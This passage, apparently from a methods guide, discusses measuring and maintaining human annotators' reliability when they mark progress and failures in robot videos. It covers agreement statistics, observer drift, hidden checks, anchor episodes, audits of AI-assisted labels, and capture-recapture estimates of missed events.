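Neither column measures how many failures an annotator missed. The kappa measures agreement on whether a clip contains any failure. Clips with failures had 2.6 on average, so two annotators could agree even if each found a different one. The overlap covers only failures that both annotators found. The kappa for assigning failures to one of six broad categories, which was 0.66, comes closer because it counts unmatched failures as disagreements.

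Agreement also varied with the kind of failure. Failures of task progress, such as a failed grasp or an unfinished task, are the closest to what a reward model needs. Their kappa was 0.79 and their overlap was 0.64. For physically implausible events, kappa was 0.63 and overlap was 0.53. The overlap scores may partly reflect how long each kind of failure lasts, because the measure is biased against short events.

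When the team merged the two records, two spans that overlapped by at least 0.6 became one failure, running from the earlier start to the later end. Otherwise, the team counted them as two separate failures. The average overlap was only 0.61, so many matched pairs probably fell below the threshold. If both records mark a failure as two seconds long, a shift of more than half a second between them is enough to bring the overlap below 0.6. A project that trains a reward model on merged intervals should check that its own rule doesn't record one failure as two.

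Agreement is much higher when annotators judge only the final result. In *PROVE*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 6,500 runs of a simulated household robot, each attempting one short action such as closing a fridge. The annotators saw the instruction, the starting scene and the last frames from several cameras. A second annotator independently judged 1,000 of the runs and gave the same verdict on 95.4 per cent of them.

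That percentage isn't directly comparable with the kappas in *RoboGAZE*. The first annotators labelled 58 per cent of all runs as successes. If the second annotator used the two verdicts in similar proportions, chance agreement would be about 51 per cent and kappa would be about 0.91, well above 0.74. The videos and tasks also differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder it is to find failures than to judge outcomes. But an annotator judging how a short action ended has little to search for and doesn't have to decide when anything began.

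Agreement on final success is not evidence that progress annotations are reliable. If a robot drops a mug twice and then puts it in the rack, two annotators can agree that it succeeded without noticing either drop.

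## Running reliability checks through a project and correcting observer drift

The agreement measured in a pilot may not last through a large project, which can run for months while annotators tire, leave, join and settle into habits. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three paid students who labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Kappa for the whole collection was 0.76, which is excellent on the usual scale for that version of kappa. But kappa for individual batches fell from 0.92 in the first to 0.60 in the seventh, with more than half of the fall between the fourth and fifth.

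A decline in agreement between annotators may come from observer drift, a gradual change in how a person applies the same definitions. It may also come from harder material, new staff or boredom. Repeated double annotation can show that agreement has changed, but finding the cause usually requires a fixed record for comparison.

### Choosing episodes for double annotation

Software should select episodes for double annotation at random before anyone has annotated them, and send them to the second annotator as ordinary work. A manager who picks them by hand may favour short videos or episodes that already look suspicious, neither of which represent the rest.

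A simple random draw of 200 episodes might include only three by an annotator who joined last month. Setting a minimum number of episodes for each annotator, week, range of video lengths and agent version is safer. If some groups then make up a larger share of the sample than of the project, the overall score has to weight each group by its share of the project. Suppose long episodes make up a fifth of the project but half of the double-annotated sample, and the share of marks paired is 0.80 for short episodes and 0.60 for long ones. The unweighted average is 0.70, but the figure for the project is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.76.

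The precision of the score depends on how many episodes are annotated twice, and hardly at all on what fraction of the project they make up. Rare events require the most episodes. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Non-Specialist Observers in the Behavioural Assessment*, a study of elephant welfare, observers scored about 20 videos twice. For rare behaviours such as trunk swinging, the margins of error were too wide to say whether two of the observers were consistent. Regressions, where a robot loses progress, pose the same problem. If one occurs every two episodes, 20 episodes contain about ten, and if two annotators both mark the same seven, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent.

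Because marks in one episode tend to go right or wrong together, they count for less than the same number of independent marks. If there are n marks in total, m per episode, and ρ is the correlation between marks in the same episode, then

$$\text{effective number of marks} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

With 100 episodes of 14 marks each and a correlation of 0.2 between marks in the same episode, the 1,400 marks give about as much precision as 390 independent ones. If three-quarters of the marks have a partner, the margin of error on that share is about 4.3 percentage points either way, instead of the 2.3 it would be if all 1,400 were independent.

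Resampling whole episodes instead of single marks gives the wider margin without requiring a value for ρ. The software draws 100 episodes from the 100 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the score. It repeats this a couple of thousand times, and the interval spans the middle 95 per cent of the results.

### Observers who think nobody is checking

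Even a well-chosen sample can mislead if annotators know which episodes are in it. In *Reliability assessment of observation data*, Reid (1970) measured observers' accuracy when they knew they were being checked and again when they believed nobody could check them. Every observer was markedly less accurate in the second condition. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, put the average drop at 25 percentage points between the end of training and the first secret check. Reid's observers had the difficult task of applying 33 categories after a median of six hours' training, so Taplin and Reid simplified the code and tested whether the prospect of a check would keep people careful.

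They showed 18 students a film of mothers and children in a living room, five minutes a day for twelve days. Two of the experimenters had prepared criterion records by coding the film independently, then replaying it wherever they disagreed. Each student trained until they averaged at least 70 per cent agreement with the criterion on two consecutive days. They then began what they took to be the real data collection, in one of three groups of six:

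| Group | What the experimenters told the students |
|---|---|
| No check | nobody would check their work after training |
| Random check | someone would later check about a fifth of their sheets, chosen at random |
| Spot check | checks would take place, but only in announced sessions |

Average agreement with the criterion fell from 81 per cent on the last day of training to 65 per cent on the first day of data collection. It stayed between 57 and 71 per cent for the other six days. The groups did not differ significantly overall, but the spot-check group did better on its two announced days than on the days around them.

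The result for random checks is weaker than it looks. With six students per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and nobody in the random-check group received feedback from a check during the study. The size of the drop is also uncertain. On training days, an experimenter coached each student through part of the scene before the scored part began, and this coaching stopped when data collection started. Students also finished training as soon as they had two good days, so some would have done worse afterward by chance. But neither point explains the rise on announced days, when students had no coaching either.

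Reid and DeMaster, in *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, described two small pilot studies in 1972 in which observers watched preschool children live. In the first, two observers agreed 82 per cent of the time on the last day of training. After that, they believed they were watching different children, but for part of each day they were unknowingly watching the same one. Their agreement fell at once to 27 per cent and never rose above 42 per cent. In the second, four observers expected checks to be announced. They agreed 76 and 72 per cent of the time on the two days with announced checks, and 57 to 66 per cent on days without them. After the four happened to attend a lecture that described Reid's 1970 deception, their agreement was close to the training standard later that day but dropped again the next day.

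Taplin and Reid called these falls observer drift, but the falls were abrupt and the observers could recover within a day. Most of the change was probably in how carefully the observers worked, and less in how they understood the categories.

Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues showed in *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (1973) that observers can adjust their criteria to match those of the person checking them. Two assessors each used their own version of the same code, and observers who knew which assessor would check them agreed more with that assessor than with the other. When observers didn't know they were being checked, they agreed less with both assessors and recorded less disruptive behaviour than either did. Annotators who think no one is checking may likewise leave more regressions unmarked, and agreement scores from announced checks would not reveal this.

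Annotation software makes secret checks much easier than they were in the 1970s, when a second observer usually had to be in the room. Annotators should know that checks take place, but the interface should not show which episodes they cover.

### Consensual drift

Annotators who confer can change how they mark in the same way, which is called consensual drift. Suppose two annotators discuss a robot that lets a cup slip and catches it at once, and decide that such slips aren't worth marking. Before the discussion, each made 14 marks per episode and 11 of them paired, a share of 0.79. Afterwards, each makes 11 marks and 10 pair, a share of 0.91. Agreement has improved because both have stopped marking the events they found hardest. Comparing the annotators with each other cannot detect this drift, but comparing their marks with a criterion record that includes the slips can.

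An experiment described in *The effects of feedback on observer reliability* produced this effect in a laboratory. Observers worked in pairs, and the researchers varied what feedback they received:

| Feedback | Agreement within the pair | Agreement with the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores | rose | rose |
| Agreement within the pair only | rose | fell |
| None | fell | fell |

A project that shows annotators only how often they agree with their colleagues gives them the same kind of feedback as the observers in the middle row. Observers also agreed more with their own partner than with members of other pairs who had the same kind of feedback. The project should therefore split each annotator's double-annotated episodes among several partners, including people outside the annotator's usual team.

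Alan Kazdin recommended several remedies for observer drift in his 1977 review of reliability in behavioural observation. Observers can keep training together throughout a study, as long as they code shared recordings and receive feedback against a fixed criterion. If the sessions are on video, observers can code them in random order, so that drift doesn't line up with the stages of the study. Researchers can also bring in newly trained observers periodically and compare them with the experienced ones. The newcomers should learn from the original rules and criterion records, because experienced observers would pass on the habits that the comparison is meant to detect.

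### How common drift is

Later evidence from people who code video for research is mixed. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* found little variation over nine months, although it cites an earlier study of athletes' behaviour in which coding shifted after a week. In *Good role models*, a video study of how parents brush their teeth, every examiner passed a strict calibration at the start. A colleague then coded ten randomly chosen videos without seeing the earlier results, and the comparison showed that one examiner's coding of brushing movements had drifted.

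School tests provide a larger but more indirect example. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* found that the company's essay scorers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The net effect on students was under one point, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. Opposite shifts can cancel in a student's total score, but they would not cancel in a reward model, which could learn to penalize slips too little and reward half-finished placements too much.

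There is less research on paid data annotators. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) lists drift in manual labelling among the factors that earlier work on changing data had not adequately addressed. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) identified nine people in an image-labelling dataset who had passed its attention checks but lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a session. They picked these nine for their decline, so the finding shows that attention checks can miss such a drop, but not how often this happens. They also cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7 per cent of healthy mammograms in the early morning and 71.7 per cent in the late morning. Checks run only at the start of a shift would miss such a change.

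The tweet study has the most detailed timing data. As agreement fell, two of the three students gave the same label to longer and longer runs of tweets, a possible sign that they had stopped thinking about each one. Speed was unrelated to agreement. The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues therefore recommend short deadlines for each batch and, where feasible, shared sessions in which everyone labels the same tweets at once.

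That advice is risky for progress marks. The software hid the students' labels from each other, but three people who label the same tweet within a minute may well be sitting together and talking. Without a criterion record, a kappa of 0.98 could reflect accuracy or consensus. The wide gaps also came mostly in the later batches, which coincided with deadlines and the end of term, so they may be a symptom of the decline rather than its cause. The paper's suggestion to have annotators redo a small fixed set of items at the start of each batch is sounder.

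A team's average quality can also fall when no individual annotator has changed. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), which presents a dataset of paraphrases in news interviews, reports that paid annotators recruited in later rounds passed fewer quality checks and took longer, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Scoring each annotator as well as the whole team would distinguish this kind of decline from drift.

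### When the agent changes too

Ellgring (1978), in *Comment to J. Rojahn*, asked how researchers can distinguish observer drift from a real change in behaviour. This is particularly hard in reward learning, because the aim is to change the agent's behaviour. By a second round of annotation, such as the one in the Playhouse tower-building exercise, the agent is better and the annotators are more experienced or more tired.

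Suppose annotators placed an average of 14 marks per episode in January and place 10 in June. The new agent may fumble less, leaving less to mark, or the annotators may have become less thorough. To find out, the project slips a random sample of January's episodes into June's work, and the annotators now place an average of 11 marks per episode on them.

| | January's episodes | June's episodes |
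|---|---|---|
| January's standards | 14 | unknown |
| June's standards | 11 | 10 |

The January videos have not changed, so the fall from 14 to 11 marks is due to drift. The remaining fall, from 11 to 10, is due to differences between the episodes.

January's annotators never saw June's episodes, so the empty cell can only be estimated. They would have placed 13 marks per episode if drift removes a fixed number of marks, or 12.7 (10 × 14/11) if it removes a fixed proportion. Annotators newly trained to the original standard, as Kazdin suggested, could provide a rough check.

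Splitting the marks by sign can change what a developer concludes about the agent. The 14, 11 and 10 marks might divide like this:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| January's episodes, marked in January | 10 | 4 |
| January's episodes, marked again in June | 9 | 2 |
| June's episodes, marked in June | 9 | 1 |

The agent seems to make a quarter as many mistakes as it did in January according to the original marks, but it makes half as many when both periods are marked by June's standards.

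The comparison works only if the January sample is random. If someone chose the episodes with the most marks, the count would probably fall on a second viewing even without drift. The same annotators should do the second pass, in the same proportions, or the difference will include the effect of staff changes. The sample also has to be large enough to estimate the drift precisely. If the change in marks has a standard deviation of 4 across episodes, 60 episodes would estimate a drift of 3 marks to within about 1. Even then, the result shows only that standards have changed. The annotators may have been overeager in January and closer to the written rules in June, so some of the repeated episodes need a criterion record.

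*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used hidden repeats to check its two annotators, who labelled passages from research papers with a set of labels that included "annoying". Of 80 repeated items, one annotator kept the original label on 61 and the other on 67. Few of the changes moved an item into or out of "annoying", so the repeats gave little sign of a steady shift in that label. Yet the second annotator's rate of "annoying" for items from 2026 papers was flat within each batch but rose from 5.6 per cent in the first to 10.0 per cent in the second, which was labelled on a different day.

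Because the items came in random order, that jump affected every group of papers alike, so it distorted comparisons between groups less than it distorted the overall rate. A reward-learning project can't shuffle everything, since June's episodes don't exist yet in January. But it can leave some of January's episodes unmarked and mix them into June's work, so that the reward model gets marks for the January and June agents made under the same standards.

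### A routine for the project

The routine starts with a few dozen episodes that have criterion records. Two experts independently annotate each episode frame by frame, replay the points where they differ, and write down the reason for each decision. *Bill Gates MET Master Coding Brief* (2018), guidance on observing teachers, describes a similar process in which experts agree on the scores and the reasons for them. The resulting videos then serve as examples, practice material and tests of accuracy. Annotators should never see the answers to the test episodes.

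New annotators then need to train until their marks match the criterion records closely enough on difficult episodes as well as easy ones. Taplin and Reid found a correlation of −0.52 between scene complexity and observers' accuracy, and they worried that people can pass on easy material and then fail on the real work. They suggested training people well beyond the required standard, to leave room for a later drop. For a project that needs 70 per cent agreement and expects to lose 16 points, that means training to 86 per cent. Taplin and Reid didn't test this advice, and extra training would do nothing about a habit that develops later.

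After training, the project inserts anchor episodes into everyone's queue. Each anchor has a fixed criterion record and looks like any other episode. Anchors should appear at different times of day, and the pool should be large enough that an annotator rarely sees the same one twice. Old anchors become recognisable when the robot or camera changes, so each new version of the agent needs its own. The experts who prepare the anchors may also have drifted, which they can check by annotating a few of the original anchors again without looking at the old records.

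A retraining trigger has to allow for chance. Suppose an annotator found 85 per cent of the criterion events at the end of training, and now sees five anchors a week with 14 events each. With the same correlation of 0.2 within episodes, the weekly score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so only a score below about 69 per cent would stand out. Over four weeks the standard error halves, and the threshold rises to about 77 per cent. If nobody has drifted, a team of 12 checked against such a threshold every week would still produce about one false alarm a month. The first response to a low score should therefore be to watch the anchors in question, before retraining the annotator.

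The anchors and the double annotations also help to locate a problem when someone reads them together:

| What the project sees | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator gets worse on anchors | drift or fatigue in that person | review the missed events together, then test on new anchors |
| Everyone gets worse on anchors, but agreement stays high | consensual drift | retrain the whole team against the criterion |
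| Agreement falls, but anchor scores hold | new episodes are harder, or the rules don't cover them | clarify the rules and add anchors from the new episodes |
| Marks per episode fall, but anchor scores hold | the agent has changed | leave the annotators alone |

Retraining an annotator corrects only their future marks. The work they have done since they last did well on a set of anchors may need review, starting with the kind of event they missed.

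Deliberate changes to the rules need the same care, because they also leave one dataset with two standards. *PrionNER* (2026), a set of labelled medical texts about prion disease, refined its guidelines during annotation. For instance, the annotators did not label "brain" as an anatomical location at first, but later they did. The team resolved such differences in a single final version of the training data and did not keep a separate copy of each annotator's labels, so it could not formally compare the annotators afterwards. A project should save every original annotation with its date, its author and the version of the guidelines in force.

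When two annotations of an episode conflict, another person adjudicates, and that decision becomes the final record. The adjudicator should annotate the episode before seeing either version, because it is easy to accept a plausible mark already on the screen. Adjudicating a random sample of the episodes on which both versions agree is also worthwhile, because errors shared by both versions don't produce conflicts.

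### The Event2Reward audit

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) followed much of this procedure on robot videos. Its annotations record when a robot stalls, loses progress and recovers, loses progress for good, or gets no further before the recording ends. A reward model then learns, for example, that the frames after a dropped cup should score lower than the frame just before the drop. The team inspected about 100,000 recordings and kept 72,592.

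An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, annotated the recordings first, in one coarse pass and one detailed pass. A person then annotated each retained episode without access to the model's annotations. Third-party reviewers examined every episode with conflicting events or boundaries, or with missing information, and made their own annotation before looking at the other two.

The team published detailed results for one source, RoboArena, with 8,146 retained episodes and ten human annotators. GPT-5.6 Sol and a human annotator agreed on the main category of event in 87.56 per cent of the episodes. The comparison used only one person per episode, so it doesn't show how often two people would agree. The figure also leaves out timing and isn't corrected for chance agreement, which could be considerable because 90 per cent of these episodes were failures.

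| Outcome for the 8,146 episodes | Number |
|---|---|
| Sent to a third party | 1,370 |
| – reviewer supported the human version | 1,079 |
| – reviewer supported the machine version | 230 |
| – both versions needed changes | 47 |
| – still unresolved | 14 |
| Not sent to a third party | 6,776 |
| – inspected in a blind audit | 800 |
| – needed correction, of those inspected | 26 |

The two versions disagreed about the main category in 1,013 episodes. At least 357 of the referrals must therefore have had some other cause, such as a boundary conflict or missing information, and the 87.56 per cent figure includes all of these referrals as agreement.

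The blind audit covers errors that don't show up as conflicts. After weighting for how the team drew the sample, 3.24 per cent of the episodes with no detected conflict needed a correction, which suggests about 220 across the whole group. If the reviewers and auditors were right, the human version was sound in about 94 per cent of all RoboArena episodes and the machine version in about 83 per cent. However, the auditors worked from the same definitions as everyone else and could have missed the same errors as the annotators.

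Two versions had a boundary conflict if they placed a boundary at least a tenth of the episode's effective length apart. In a one-minute episode, they could place the start of a two-second slip five seconds apart without triggering a review. In a five-minute episode, they could place it almost 30 seconds apart. A relative limit lets the team compare videos with different frame rates, but projects that need precise times for brief regressions should add a limit in seconds.

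The audit pools the whole project, so it can't show whether any of the ten annotators drifted. The machine's labels are often wrong, but they could help because they are a fixed reference as long as the model and its instructions stay the same. If one annotator's agreement with them fell from month to month while the other nine held steady on similar episodes, that annotator would be the one to check. If agreement fell for all ten, the cause could be consensual drift or a new agent whose episodes are harder for the model to judge, and the project would still need anchor episodes to tell which.

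## Estimating the progress that annotators missed

When two annotators both miss an event, their records match at that point, just as they would if nothing had happened. No measure of agreement can distinguish these cases, because it is computed only from the annotators' records. Anchor episodes can reveal events that both annotators missed, but only if the experts noticed those events when they prepared the criterion record.

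Suppose a robot assembles small appliances, and a batch of videos contains 60 events that the guidelines say to mark. Thirty are obvious, such as picking up a part or dropping it in plain view, and an annotator marks each of these with a probability of 0.95. The other 30 are subtle, such as a plug sliding the last few millimetres into its socket or a part shifting slightly out of line. For these the detection rate is only 0.20. Two annotators work independently, so the chance that both mark an event is 0.95² for an obvious event and 0.20² for a subtle one. On average, this gives:

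| | Obvious events | Subtle events | All events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each annotator marks | 28.5 | 6.0 | 34.5 |
| Both mark | 27.1 | 1.2 | 28.3 |
| Only one marks | 2.9 | 9.6 | 12.5 |
| Both miss | 0.1 | 19.2 | 19.3 |

The share of marks paired is 2 × 28.3/69, or 0.82, which many projects would accept. Yet about 19 events, nearly a third of the total, have no mark from either annotator, and almost all of those are subtle. If the annotators stopped marking subtle events, the share of marks paired would rise to 0.95, but the number of events that both missed would rise to 30.

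### Why people miss events

Some marks may be missing because annotators weren't asked for them. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes asking annotators to mark "conspicuous" progress and "conspicuous" errors or mistakes. An annotator who ignored the plug would have done as asked. However, the guidelines in the paper's appendix ask for anything that brings the solver closer to completing the instruction. It is therefore unclear how small an event the Playhouse annotators were meant to mark, but the video has no mark at that point either way.

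People also tend to divide activity at large visible changes. In event segmentation experiments, which the psychologist Darren Newtson began in the 1970s, viewers press a button whenever one meaningful action ends and another begins. Their presses tend to cluster where the actor's posture or movement changes most. A plug settling into its socket produces very little visible change compared with a robot arm swinging across a table.

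If an event is hard to see, people may miss it again on a second look. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, had people search for a letter T among Ls and showed them every display twice. If misses are random, people should miss a share P₁ × P₂ of the targets both times, where P₁ and P₂ are the miss rates on the two showings. If they always miss the same targets, that share should equal the smaller of P₁ and P₂.

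With white letters on plain grey, the misses were almost entirely random. With letters of varying contrast on a mottled background, people missed more targets and often missed the same ones twice, especially the faint ones, though they could look at each display for as long as they liked. The experiment compared each person with themselves, so it doesn't show that two people miss the same targets, but faintness is a property of the display and probably affects everyone. In the 60-event example, each annotator misses 42.5 per cent of the events. If the misses were random, both annotators would miss 18 per cent of the events, but they both miss 32 per cent.

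Rare events are also easy to miss. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched displays somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only one display in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff repeated the test in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), but let half of their 20 observers press a key to reverse their previous answer. Observers without the key missed 10 per cent of common targets and 31 per cent of rare ones. Those with it missed 4 and 10 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

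Many of the misses were therefore response errors by people who had seen the target but answered too fast. This is encouraging for annotators who can go back, but the groups were small, and each observer saw only 20 of the rarest targets. The key also helped only with targets that people realised they had missed, and an annotator who never noticed the plug has no reason to rewind.

Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, used a display that kept changing, which is closer to video. People watched 35 coloured discs for 15 minutes and pressed a key whenever one turned green. Each target stayed green for about two seconds, and people missed a larger share of targets when there were 10 in a session than when there were 60. In another experiment, people watched for a colour and an orientation at once, and missed each more often when it was the rarer of the two.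 A general loss of alertness can't explain that result, because both kinds of target appeared in the same session. Annotators may likewise miss a larger share of regressions in videos where successful steps greatly outnumber failures.

Rarity raises miss rates most when targets are loosely defined. *How did I miss that?*, a laboratory study modelled on radiology, had people look for certain specific objects and for anything that belonged to certain categories. When the two kinds of target were equally common, people missed 9 per cent of the specific objects and 23 per cent of the category targets. When the category targets were rarer, they missed 5 and 37.5 per cent respectively. "The robot drops the part" is a specific target, while "the robot makes a clear mistake" is a category, so a guideline that lists common mistakes may reduce omissions as well as disagreements.

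Attention also declines with time. Research on vigilance goes back to Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a clock hand for an occasional double tick, and later studies found a decline within as little as 10 minutes. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that vigilance studies use brief signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Video falls between the two, because an event passes quickly but the annotator can replay it.

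Inattentional blindness is a failure to notice something visible while attending to something else. In two well-known examples, many viewers of a film overlooked an actor in a gorilla suit, and people examining a lung scan overlooked a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted. *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog of the incidental finding problem* distinguishes these cases from ordinary misses because the observers were not looking for gorillas. An annotator who is following the gripper could similarly overlook a part that the robot's elbow knocks over. The paper also describes a related problem, in which finding one target makes people more likely to miss a second.

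Most of these experiments gave people less control than annotation software does:

| Reason for missing events | Could people look again? |
|---|---|
| Low visibility | yes, the display stayed until they answered |
| Rarity, in still displays | yes, and one group could also reverse its last answer |
| Rarity, in a moving display | no |
| Declining vigilance | usually not, because the signals were brief |
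| Inattentional blindness | not in the gorilla film; radiologists could scroll through the lung scan |
| Segmentation at large changes | usually not |

None of these studies tested people marking progress in a robot video that they could pause and replay. Replay should help with events that annotators half-noticed or were too slow to mark. It is less likely to help with events that never caught their attention. In the lung-scan experiment, most radiologists missed the gorilla even though they could scroll back.

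### The capture-recapture estimate

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second sample. If half of the second sample carries a mark, the first catch was probably about half of the population. For annotators A and B, who make $n_A$ and $n_B$ marks and share m, the same reasoning gives

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \, n_B}{m}$$

In the example, B marked 28.3 of the 34.5 events that A marked, or 82 per cent. If B also marked 82 per cent of all events, B's 34.5 marks imply a total of 34.5/0.82, or 42. The two annotators together marked 40.7 different events, so by this estimate they missed between one and two, but they actually missed 19.

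The estimate is too low because A's marks are a poor sample of the events. Obvious events make up half of the total but 83 per cent of A's marks, so B's success on A's marks says little about how B does on subtle events. If p is the detection rate of an event, and is the same for both annotators, then in a large sample

$$\frac{\hat{N}}{N} \approx \frac{(\text{average of } p)^2}{\text{average of } p^2} = \frac{0.575^2}{0.471} = 0.70$$

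The ratio is 1 only if every event is equally easy to detect. Collecting more episodes makes the estimate more precise but leaves it 30 per cent too low.

Marks made where nothing had happened push the estimate up. If each annotator added three such marks and none of them paired, the estimate would rise from 42 to 50, which is closer to 60 only because two errors partly cancel. The estimate also depends on how close in time two marks must be to count as a pair. For the two annotators who made seven and six marks in a five-minute episode, it is 21 events at a tolerance of 1 second, 8.4 at 3 seconds and 7 at 6 seconds. Annotators who confer will share more marks, which lowers the estimate.

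### What software inspectors learned about the bias

Software engineers have used this method since the 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected the same document. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) reports that inspections find only 57 per cent of defects on average. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared the estimates with the actual number of defects in requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors.

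The error doesn't always go in that direction. *Evaluation of capture recapture models*, which used defects that arose naturally in student projects, found that estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns that estimates are occasionally far too high or far too low, which makes it hard to trust any single one.

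Inspectors' records can differ because some people are better at finding defects, or because some defects are easier to find. The basic formula already allows for differences between people. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman adds a correction for small samples:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_A + 1)(n_B + 1)}{m + 1} - 1$$

El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated pairs of inspectors under 48 sets of conditions and preferred Chapman's version for deciding whether a document needs another inspection. Using it led to better decisions than never inspecting again. But it doesn't account for differences between defects, and it still estimates the 60 events at 42. A team that required annotators to find 90 per cent of events would stop at 68 per cent, believing the annotators had found 97 per cent.

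For differences between defects, Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife, which uses the number of events that only one person found. If k annotators mark D different events between them, and $f_1$ of those have a mark from only one annotator, the simplest version is

$$\hat{N} = D + \frac{k-1}{k} \, f_1$$

With two annotators, this gives 40.7 + 12.5/2, or 47. Four annotators with the same detection rates would mark about 47.7 different events, 12.3 of them only once, and the estimate would rise to 57. That estimate is good, but it requires four independent passes and depends on even subtle events having a 20 per cent chance of detection. Adding annotators would not reveal events that none of them could see.

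Another correction is to estimate each kind of event separately. The basic formula gives 28.5²/27.1, or 30, for the obvious events and 6²/1.2, also 30, for the subtle ones. But in a batch this small, there is a 29 per cent chance that the annotators mark no subtle events in common, in which case the formula divides by zero. A project would have to pool several hundred subtle events, and would still underestimate the total if some subtle events were harder to see than others.

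Errors in past estimates can also help correct new ones. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, combined a filtering technique with a factor based on experience and report better estimates. Briand and colleagues had less success adjusting their estimates using the errors from other inspections. For robot videos, such an adjustment would need updating whenever the robot, task or camera changed the mix of obvious and subtle events.

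A second observer that misses different events can remove the bias more directly. Wildlife researchers often compare two observers of the same animals, and one can be a machine. *Deep learning algorithm outperforms experienced human observer at detection of blue whale D-calls* (Miller, Madhusudhana and colleagues, 2023) compared an analyst with an automated detector on recordings from the Antarctic. The detector was more accurate than experienced analysts and, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *AI better than humans at detecting blue whale calls* adds, it doesn't get tired.

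Suppose a sensor log records 80 per cent of the robot's events, whether or not they are easy to see. It would contain 48 of the 60 events, including 27.6 of the 34.5 that a human annotator marked. The estimate is then 34.5 × 48/27.6 = 60, which is the true total. The annotator's preference for obvious events no longer biases the estimate, because the log detects obvious and subtle events at the same rate.

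| Method | Average estimate for the 60 events |
|---|---|
| Two annotators, basic formula | 42 |
| Two annotators, Chapman's version | 42 |
| Two annotators, jackknife | 47 |
| Four annotators, jackknife | 57 |
| Two annotators, each kind of event separately | 60, but unstable in small samples |
| One annotator and an unbiased sensor log | 60 |

With two human annotators, the basic estimate is more reliable when it is high than when it is low. If it is high, and the pairing and false marks have been checked, the annotators probably missed many events. An estimate near zero is weaker evidence that they missed few, because both may be missing the same kind of event.

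### Slow review of a random sample

Capture-recapture estimates how many events annotators missed but doesn't locate them. The most direct way to find them is to have experts slowly review randomly chosen episodes, using every camera angle and following each object in turn.

At the pace of the *RoboGAZE* annotators, one thorough review of a five-minute episode would take two hours. It is faster to review only a sample of the stretches in which neither annotator placed a mark. Suppose a project has 50,000 such stretches, each ten seconds long. Experts review 300 of them, chosen at random from different episodes, and find a missed event in 12, or 4 per cent. If no stretch contains more than one, both annotators missed about 2,000 events across the project, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1,000 to 3,400.

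Experts also miss events. Suppose there are 30 subtle events and experts find only 15, including all those that either annotator marked. An annotator who marked 6 would seem to have a detection rate of 0.40 instead of 0.20. Slow review therefore tends to overstate detection rates for the hardest events.

Asking reviewers to take more care may not be enough. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed to remove people's tendency to miss rare targets, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback from an eye tracker about areas the person hadn't looked at. The effect did disappear when researchers asked people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present. A reviewer could similarly pick the moment in each silence that looks most like a regression. Someone must still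 decide whether it is one, and in a later experiment the effect returned when people made that second decision. Sensor data or another camera angle would help reviewers make it.

### Planted events

A project can also insert events whose times it already knows and count how many the annotators mark. Many countries require airports to test screeners this way, using a system called Threat Image Projection that adds pictures of weapons or explosives to X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners learn at once when they have found a planted image, and those whose monthly scores fall too low have to retrain.

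For robot videos, staging an event is more convincing than editing one in. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset in which operators controlling a robot deliberately fumbled grasps, dropped objects and placed them inaccurately. The recordings were meant as training examples of failure and recovery, but a project could use similar ones to test its annotators if the operator logged the time of each mistake. A simulator could cause a drop at an exact frame.

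Planted events can change how people search, which complicates the estimate. Becker and colleagues gave people 250 ordinary displays, a tenth of which contained a target. Adding 50 displays with planted targets, and telling people afterwards where each target was, improved detection of the ordinary targets. False alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. An earlier version of the method, which put the extra targets in a single burst, raised both detection and false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

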